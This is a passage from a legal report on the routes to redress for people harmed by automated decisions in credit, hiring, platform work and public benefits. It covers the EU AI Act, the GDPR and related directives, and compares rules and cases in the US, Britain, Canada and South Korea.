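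Lena probably can't benefit from this procedure either, because it protects consumers in their dealings with traders, and a job seeker is not normally a consumer. A trade union might help her under national employment law instead.

### Which rights apply already?

Lena's story is set in 2028 because someone rejected in December 2026 is in a much weaker position. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. Technical standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time.

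The new Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which define what counts as high-risk and set most duties for high-risk systems. These sections will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The duty to notify people and the impact assessment are in Section 3, so both are postponed. Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026.

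Articles 77, 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On this reading, the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although nobody yet has to tell applicants that AI was used in decisions about them.

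It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". A job applicant could argue that a recruitment program is covered simply because Annex III lists that type of system. The employer could answer that Article 6(2), which makes the listed systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027, so no recruitment program legally counts as high-risk today.

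Even if the applicant won that argument, Article 111(2) would create another obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every recruitment program in use in December 2026 is already on the market, and design changes made before December 2027 don't count. Read literally, the Act therefore gives today's applicant no right to an explanation, whether or not the program is already high-risk.

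The employer has the stronger case on the wording, because the exemption in Article 111(2) refers to the whole Regulation except for the banned practices in Article 5. The applicant's best reply is that the exemption exists to spare companies from redesigning and recertifying products, and that explaining a decision requires neither. The recital on the exemption partly supports this, since it concentrates on selling further units of an existing product. White & Case do not discuss the question, and until a court answers it, applicants would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

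Complaints under Article 85 are more useful at present because they can concern rules that already apply. For example, a job applicant could report a video interview program that infers candidates' emotions. The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025 and probably covers recruitment.

The exemption for older systems will also outlast the delay. If a vendor sells one copy of a program in November 2027, an employer could buy the same program in 2029 and owe applicants neither a notice nor an explanation, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those used by private employers have no final date. How long a system stays exempt will depend largely on whether retraining its model counts as a significant change in design, and vendors of hiring software have a reason to argue that it does not.

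Two pending references to the Court of Justice, C-806/24 and C-245/25, may do little to clarify Article 86. In the first, *Yettel Bulgaria*, a court in Sofia asked about the automated calculation of a phone customer's charges and what explanation the customer could demand. National courts referred both cases before Article 86 began to apply, so the Court could answer them without deciding how the article works.

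### Is this the right law for redress?

Sacchetto and Carrer argue that the Act began as an attempt to protect people but ended up classifying products by risk, an approach that favours the companies that build and use AI. Demková worries that the right to an explanation may do harm if it persuades legislators that people need no further remedy.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it is mainly a product-safety law. An electrical safety law can take a dangerous toaster off the market, but someone whose kitchen burns down claims compensation under a different law. Article 2 leaves data protection and consumer law intact and lets countries give workers more protection, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The AI Act would help Lena find evidence for a compensation claim under equality law.

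This account of how the Act works is fair, but it assumes another law will provide the remedy. A recital in the Act states that EU and national law already offer effective remedies. Wendehorst and Dorffner tested that assumption on credit checks in Austria. They found several possible claims for damages, and good arguments that the lender should have to prove it would have refused the loan anyway. They still expected such claims to be laborious and often unsuccessful.

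Some mistakes may break no other law. Suppose the program had overlooked Lena's accounting qualification instead of penalising her parental leave. She would have good reason to want a second look, but a private employer is generally free to reject a qualified applicant by mistake as long as it does not discriminate. Data protection law might let her have the record corrected, but it would not require the employer to interview her.

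An earlier study Wendehorst wrote for the Austrian government proposed individual rights such as the right to an explanation, and it contributed, at least indirectly, to Parliament adding that right as Article 86 in 2023. She and Dorffner now suggest that countries let people file individual complaints about missing explanations, as they already can about breaches of data protection law. Austria could do this in its own legislation, without waiting for the EU to amend the Act again.

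## Do other EU laws fill the gaps?

Lena can use the AI Act to ask why a screening program gave her a low score, but she needs another law to get the decision changed or to be compensated for the harm. Data protection law, the rules for platform workers, product liability law and equality law all offer some help. Legislators wrote each for a different problem, so what a person can claim depends largely on what kind of decision went wrong.

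### Data protection rights for a refused borrower

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helps most when a decision is based on false data. Ana's bank refused her a loan because her file contained another woman's default. Under Article 15 she can demand a copy of her data, and under Article 16 she can have the error corrected. The bank normally has one month to respond. Both rights apply whether a computer or a person turned her down.

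Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

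These rights let Ana have the decision reviewed, but they do not guarantee her a loan. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be independent, and a bank that admits it was wrong about the default can still refuse to lend.

Often one company calculates a score and another turns the customer away. The Court of Justice of the EU considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

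If the Court had accepted that argument, she would have had no one to ask for an explanation. The lender could not explain its decision, and SCHUFA, which could explain the score, claimed it had not made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone with an insufficient score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if no customer objects.

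A refused borrower can therefore demand an explanation from the bureau itself and challenge it to name the exception that permits its scoring. How much reliance counts as strong is less clear. A bank that rejects 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores plainly meets the test, but one that rejects 60 might not, and the borrower cannot see the bank's rejection rate.

People who know whom to ask may still not get a useful answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

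The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which in Ana's case would mention her income but not the false default. But the Court also pointed out that people have a right to a copy of their data so that they can check whether it is correct. Ana should ask for both, because the copy would reveal the mistake.

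The judgment is more generous on trade secrets. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. This is a sensible compromise because a judge can check whether an explanation is true without publishing the model.

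It is also slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had given her nothing further. More than five years after the ruling, she was still trying to find out why she had been refused a phone contract.

### When a human is nominally involved

Because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, a company has a reason to involve an employee in the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, that involvement must be meaningful, which requires the employee to have the authority and competence to change the result. Courts have enforced this requirement. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud warnings that led it to deactivate several drivers, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that the staff's involvement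 was little more than symbolic.

The case is harder when an employee reads the file and has the power to disagree, but nearly always follows the score. The experiments on human oversight suggest that this is common. The SCHUFA judgment helps the applicant if an outside bureau calculates the score. But Ana's bank calculates its own, and the Court's reasoning was partly about the gap in legal protection that arises when three parties are involved, so the bank could argue that a person made its decision. Article 86 of the AI Act might then entitle her to an explanation, but not a review.

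The revised Consumer Credit Directive, a newer and narrower law, avoids this argument. Its rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. They let a borrower ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit check *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee signed off on the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and the lender can still refuse the loan. For someone in Ana's position, it is probably the best route to a new decision, provided that her country has put it into national law.

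### Complaints, lawsuits and compensation

Articles 77 to 82 of the GDPR give people rights that Article 85 of the AI Act does not. Ana can complain to the data protection authority, which must tell her about the progress and outcome (Article 77). If it rejects her complaint, or tells her nothing for three months, she can take it to court (Article 78). In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that judges can review the authority's decision in full, rejecting the credit bureau's argument that they should check only whether the authority had dealt with the complaint properly.

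She can also sue the bank or the bureau directly (Article 79) and have a non-profit organisation represent her (Article 80). Article 81 covers parallel lawsuits in different countries. Article 82 lets her claim compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress.

To win compensation, Ana has to prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. The company escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. If she borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at 9 percent interest instead of the bank's 6 percent, her damage would be roughly €300 in the first year. Her evidence of causation is unusually strong, because the bank's formula would have approved her without the default. If an employee had weighed the score against other factors, she would have to persuade a judge that the employee would have approved the loan.

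Compensation for distress is lower than people might expect. In its 2023 *Österreichische Post* judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that harm need not reach a threshold of seriousness to be compensated, but that a breach of the GDPR does not in itself count as damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for a person who lost control of their data in a Facebook leak. Few people will go to court for that amount, or even for €300.

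Collective action makes more sense for such sums. Since 2023, approved organisations have been able to bring representative actions over breaches of the GDPR on behalf of many consumers. If a bureau had attached false defaults to 5,000 files, a consumer association could ask a court to stop the practice and, where national rules allow, to order compensation. The same breach would have caused different losses, since some of the 5,000 never applied for credit and others lost a house purchase. Lena is not a consumer when she applies for a job, but Article 80 of the GDPR is not limited to consumers, so a suitable non-profit could still act for her if she asked it to.

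### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to these rights as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the law that postponed parts of the AI Act. Article 22 would list the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Regulators have so far read "necessary" more strictly. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

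The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they want to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court recognised in the SCHUFA case. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound".

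Member states seem to have partly agreed. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again worded the article as a right, but it appears to have kept the provision that a company may automate a contract decision that a human could have made. That would weaken borrowers' protection because lenders could justify full automation more easily, although borrowers could still demand human intervention afterwards.

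Another part of the package may matter more for redress. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. People who suspect a wrong decision often request their data to help win a dispute about something else, such as a job. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the two data protection bodies warned against automatically treating this as abuse. The Council of the EU's May draft would require a company to demonstrate abusive intent. However, one of its examples is a request meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer facing a lawsuit might argue that a claimant's request fits this description. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that concluded that the Commission's proposal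 weakens employees' data protection rights.

None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a replacement. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. Parliament has many proposed amendments to consider, and *Ranking*, by the campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy.

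### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive comes closest to a full set of remedies. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo, and its rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees.

Suppose a delivery app suspends a courier, Marco, because faulty location data made it look as if he had faked a delivery. A human must make that decision, and the company must give Marco written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can ask for an explanation, speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss the case, and request a review. The company then has two weeks to send him a precise, reasoned written reply.

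If the suspension infringed his rights, the company must rectify it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent a repetition, which can mean changing the software or no longer using it. The two weeks run from the original decision, so the deadline can pass before the company has to answer a request for review. If Marco asks for a review on 10 March, the company has until 24 March to reply, nine days after the deadline for rectifying the decision.

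These rights apply to decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*, so the company can't avoid them by adding a human to the process. If a ranking system sends Marco fewer orders for a foolish but lawful reason, it hasn't infringed his rights, so he would be entitled to an explanation and perhaps nothing else.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. The Commission usually writes to late countries within a couple of months of such a deadline, so an official count of how many met it should come in early 2027. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Marco's country is late, he has to fall back on the GDPR. The directive does not help Lena, because she applied to an ordinary employer.

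### Why product liability rarely covers a refusal

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a screening program sold before that date stays under the 1985 rules.

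The best feature of the revised Product Liability Directive is the help it gives claimants with proof. Suppose a programming fault causes home-care planning software to drop a disabled man's night visits, and he falls and breaks his hip. He has to show that the software was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury. Once he has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

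The court must presume that the program was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the program was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the injured person needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

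Rules like these would help Ana and Lena greatly, but the directive does not cover their losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. The man with the broken hip can claim his lost wages because they result from an injury, but Lena cannot claim hers because they result from a rejection and are a purely financial loss. According to a recital, financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive.

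Psychological harm could be an exception. People whom software wrongly flags for fraud may develop diagnosable depression, as some victims of Robodebt did. To win, they would have to show that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the program, rather than the office's treatment of them, made them ill. Their claim would be against the manufacturer, not the office, and courts have yet to test one like it.

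In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover losses that product liability leaves out. It would have eased claims for any damage that national law already compensates, including damage from discrimination. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They would also have presumed a causal link between a company's breach of a relevant duty and the system's output if the claimant showed that the breach had occurred, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage.

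In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made it unnecessary. The argument about product liability is weak, since the proposal's main value lay in harms that those rules do not cover. But supporters could overstate the proposal's benefits, since it created no new right to compensation and so would not have helped someone whose national law provides no compensation for a careless refusal.

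### Discrimination and the missing group data

Lena's strongest claim is under equality law, because penalising parental leave puts women at a disadvantage. EU law forbids such indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it objectively. If Lena establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

The difficulty is getting those facts. Suppose 200 similarly qualified people applied, of whom 40, nearly all women, had taken parental leave:

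| | Applicants | Reached the interview | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With parental leave | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Without parental leave | 160 | 80 | 50% |

Lena could probably shift the burden of proof to the employer if she had this table. Without it, she has only her own rejection letter, and the 29 other applicants who took leave and were turned down don't know she exists. The employer holds the figures for sex and leave, but there may be none for ethnic origin because many employers never record it. The GDPR does not help, since it gives her access only to her own data.

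The Court of Justice considered this problem in 2012, in a case brought by Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview or reasons. It held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired, but that a national court could count the company's complete refusal to give information among the facts that suggest discrimination. That gives Lena a reason to put her questions in writing, since an employer's silence might become evidence, although a polite but uninformative answer would be harder to use.

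People have won cases against scoring systems when the discrimination was visible in the rules. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a lender that had refused a man credit for building materials. The lender's system awarded points for sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine, but it could not award him compensation. Discrimination is rarely so visible in a machine-learning model, because the model can pick up the same pattern from job titles or postcodes.

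Trade unions can sometimes bring the case instead. In Bologna, three union bodies challenged the ranking that Deliveroo used to decide which riders could book shifts first. The ranking treated riders who missed a shift because of a strike or illness the same as riders who simply didn't turn up. In December 2020 the court found this discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000. The unions did not need statistics to prove discrimination, because it resulted from a rule that applied to every rider.

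Even a successful claim may bring Lena little. The court cannot make the company employ her. Austrian law gives a rejected applicant at least two months' pay if she would have got the job without the discrimination, but at most €500 if the employer proves that she would not have been hired anyway. She has six months from the rejection to bring the claim, and she could easily spend most of that time waiting for explanations.

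If Ana's bank had marked her down for her age, EU discrimination law would not have covered her. It prohibits discrimination by race and sex in access to services such as loans, but its ban on discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation covers only work. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending that ban beyond work, but member states have never agreed. Finland's own law went further, so its tribunal could consider age and language as well.

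### Which law for which harm

The table lists the most promising route for each kind of harm. It leaves out removed posts and closed social media accounts, which have their own appeals under the Digital Services Act.

| Harm | Route | Remedy | Proof needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false record leads to a refused loan | GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive | Corrected record, human review, compensation | The record was false and caused a loss | The lender can refuse again, and most losses are too small to sue over |
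| A bureau makes the same mistake in thousands of files | Representative action under the GDPR | Order to stop, sometimes compensation | A breach common to the group | Finding an organisation with the money to sue |
| An app wrongly suspends a courier | Platform Work Directive | Written reasons, review, rectification or compensation | The decision infringed the courier's rights | Late national laws |
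| A hiring program penalises parental leave | Equality law | Compensation | Facts that suggest discrimination | The employer holds the group data |
| Faulty care software leads to an injury | Product Liability Directive | Compensation from the manufacturer | Injury, defect and causation, with presumptions | Older products fall under the 1985 rules |
| A hiring program overlooks a qualification | GDPR | Corrected record | The record was wrong | No duty to reconsider the applicant if a human made the decision |

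## What routes exist outside the European Union?

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning, so the United States has decades of evidence about what happens after people receive reasons. Britain, Canada and South Korea have newer rules for automated decisions. A law can offer an affected person notice, reasons, correction of data, human review, reversal of the decision or compensation, but most of these laws offer only the first few.

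### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must state its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a low score is not a sufficient reason, and there is no exception for lenders that use complicated models.

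The official commentary on Regulation B describes a simple way to find the reasons behind a score. The lender takes the applicants who only just passed, averages their points on each factor, and looks for the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest behind. With invented averages, Ana's comparison would look like this:

| Factor | Ana's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
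|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 34 | 33 | +1 |
| Debt | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Default | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The bank would have to name the default as its main reason, and Ana would see that something was wrong. The nearest counterfactual in her case pointed to her income instead. Identifying the main reason is harder with a machine learning model that doesn't give each factor its own points. Lenders have to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different estimates can produce different reasons.

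Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bank would also have to name the credit bureau that supplied Ana's file. She could get a free copy and dispute the default. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything wrong or that it cannot verify. She could sue the bureau if it broke these rules. But the bank would not have to reconsider her application, so she would have to apply again.

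The success rate of disputes depends heavily on who makes them. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. Of the 262 who disputed a potentially important error, 206 (79 percent) got at least one change, though only about 5 percent of all participants moved into a better risk category as a result. By contrast, the three large credit bureaus reported giving relief in less than 2 percent of complaints sent through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, in 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019. The credit bureaus blamed mass complaints from credit-repair companies, which may explain part of the fall.

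Chi Chi Wu and colleagues at the National Consumer Law Center describe another problem in *Automated Injustice Redux* (2019). A bureau typically reduces a dispute to a short code and sends it to the lender that reported the debt. The lender then compares the dispute with its own records. Ana's dispute could fail because the other woman's lender might confirm only that someone with that name had defaulted.

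The credit bureau TransUnion told a car dealer that Sergio Ramirez was a potential match for a name on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only first and last names. A jury awarded more than $7,000 each to 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to another company could claim damages for the false alert in federal court. The Court considered that having an alert on file had not, by itself, harmed the other 6,332 enough for them to do so.

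### Due process for benefits and public jobs

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. Property can include a benefit that someone already receives or a secure public job. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things when deciding how much process a person should get: what the person could lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

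Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities, and many people received notices that did not explain why their budgets were being cut. In 2015, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from reducing budgets without adequate notice. The order covered the whole group, so people kept their care while the case continued, without each having to appeal.

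The lawsuit also exposed how Idaho had built the formula. Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who led the case, said in 2017 that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. In 2016 the trial judge found the formula too unreliable to satisfy due process and ordered the state to fix it. Idaho's long failure to carry out the later settlement shows that a court can stop a cut much faster than it can get a state to build a sound replacement.

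Houston's school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, but nobody could check the teachers' scores. In a May 2017 ruling, a judge noted that bad data or a coding fault could cause a mistake, and that the district did not verify the results. The district also could not easily correct one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis might change everyone else's.

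The judge did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public employer cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, the proper remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secrets protected. That remedy avoids the long disputes over disclosure that delayed the CK case in Austria. He rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too irrational to use, but let the procedural claim go to trial. The district settled that October.

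Due process has also helped people get money. Michigan settled over MiDAS after a court ruled that claimants could seek damages under the state constitution. But due process binds only the government, and even if the employer is a public hospital, a rejected job applicant like Lena has no property right in a job she never held.

### New state laws on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. They cover software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services.

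If Lena applied for a job in Denver in 2027, the employer would have to give notice that it used such software. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and tell her how to learn the system's name, version, developer and data sources. She could have false information corrected and ask for human review. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

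This definition of human review is much better than simply requiring human involvement. Unfortunately, the employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law would have required human review of an appeal where it was technically feasible, so an employer can now also object on grounds of cost. The new law also does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction. Lena could ask the employer to correct a record that she had been unemployed, but the employer would not then have to change her score of 41.

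Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, and individuals cannot sue under the act, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Individuals can still sue under discrimination law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw complains that this promise is too vague and asks for a delay of at least a year. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules. An employer that ignores a single request for review probably faces little risk of enforcement in 2027.

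California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules apply only to businesses large enough, or dependent enough on personal data, to fall under the state's privacy act. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. An employer can therefore avoid them if someone who understands the software's score considers it alongside other information and has the power to disagree with it. Colorado's law would still cover that employer if the score affected the result.

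Where California's rules apply, people can ask how the software reached a decision about them. They can also opt out of automated decisions beforehand, unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. This gives businesses a reason to offer appeals, but people they wrongly reject cannot sue under these rules.

The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the order criticised Colorado's. Elon Musk's company xAI also sued Colorado over the 2024 law. The state agreed to suspend enforcement, and the resulting court order extends the suspension to the replacement law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's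 planned request for an injunction. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so permanently overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let him argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

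The plaintiffs have won most of the important preliminary rulings. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she allowed people outside California to bring claims under the state's law. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that she also let the plaintiffs argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Lena's parental leave raises a similar issue.

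More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which covers only people who sign up. In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that would also include people who had not. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that employers made the decisions. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

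Employers made about one offer for every 13 applications submitted through Workday in 2024, so most rejections can be explained without discrimination, and individual stories of rejection are weak evidence of it. Such stories also cannot show whether older applicants failed more often when the features were on. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contains no ages. The applicants also had no way of knowing whether software scored them, though a notice like Colorado's would have told them.

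Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. If the plaintiffs win, a court can award lost pay and order changes to the software, but federal law on race and sex discrimination does not allow damages for distress in disparate-impact cases. The plaintiffs will also have less federal help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement.

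### Britain's looser rule and its missing regulator

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect in February 2026. A company that fully automates a significant decision no longer needs one of the old article's three exceptions. It can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

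The organisation must still tell people about the decision, let them give their side, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can define further. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to help people make data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days.

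A British borrower in Ana's position has an older and better option. She can take the refusal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions can bind the bank. Lena would have no comparable option in Britain. She could go to an employment tribunal over discrimination, but not over a careless rejection.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the law is "patchy and confused" and leaves some people harmed by AI without redress. People often do not know that an organisation used AI, and developers can pass liability to customers who are less able to prevent the harm. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but none specialises in it.

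According to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee wants an AI bill that would ban some uses, require advance approval for high-risk ones, and oblige organisations to disclose when AI has significant effects on people. It also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions because it considers the mere presence of a human insufficient. A single independent regulator would take complaints and punish companies. Its listed powers do not include reversing a decision about an individual, so Lena might help the regulator build a case and still not get an interview.

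The government had until 14 November to respond. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the campaign group posted on 1 December, criticises the government for missing the deadline. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, had told another committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", a statement that does not commit it to any action.

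### Canada's directive and South Korea's recalculation right

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since 2020, requires departments to assess a system's likely impact before they use it and to publish the result. Stricter duties apply at higher impact levels, where a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people about any "applicable" options for challenging a decision, but the word "applicable" means they do not have to create an appeal where none exists.

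Compliance is hard to measure because outsiders cannot easily tell which impact assessments are missing. The government's first public AI register, released in November 2025, listed more than 400 systems, while departments had published only a few dozen assessments. Many of the listed systems translate or sort documents and make no decisions about people, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. The directive is also an internal government policy and gives people no right to compensation if a department ignores it.

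People in Canada have had more success with ordinary judicial review, in which a court checks whether an official decided lawfully. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), officials had taken away two Somali women's refugee status after comparing their photographs with those of two Kenyan students. The women suspected that the government had used facial recognition software, but it refused to explain how it had compared the photographs. The Federal Court set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing, partly because the tribunal had accepted that refusal too readily.

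A challenge's success depends on showing that software affected the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), Canada's Federal Court dismissed a challenge from a man who blamed the government's Chinook software for his refused work permit, because the evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision.

South Korea's Credit Information Act would fit Ana's case unusually well. Since 2020, it has let people ask a lender to explain an automated credit assessment, submit information in their favour, have incorrect data fixed and request a recalculation. Ana could have the false default removed and then request a recalculation, which would expose the bank's mistake without requiring her to understand the formula.

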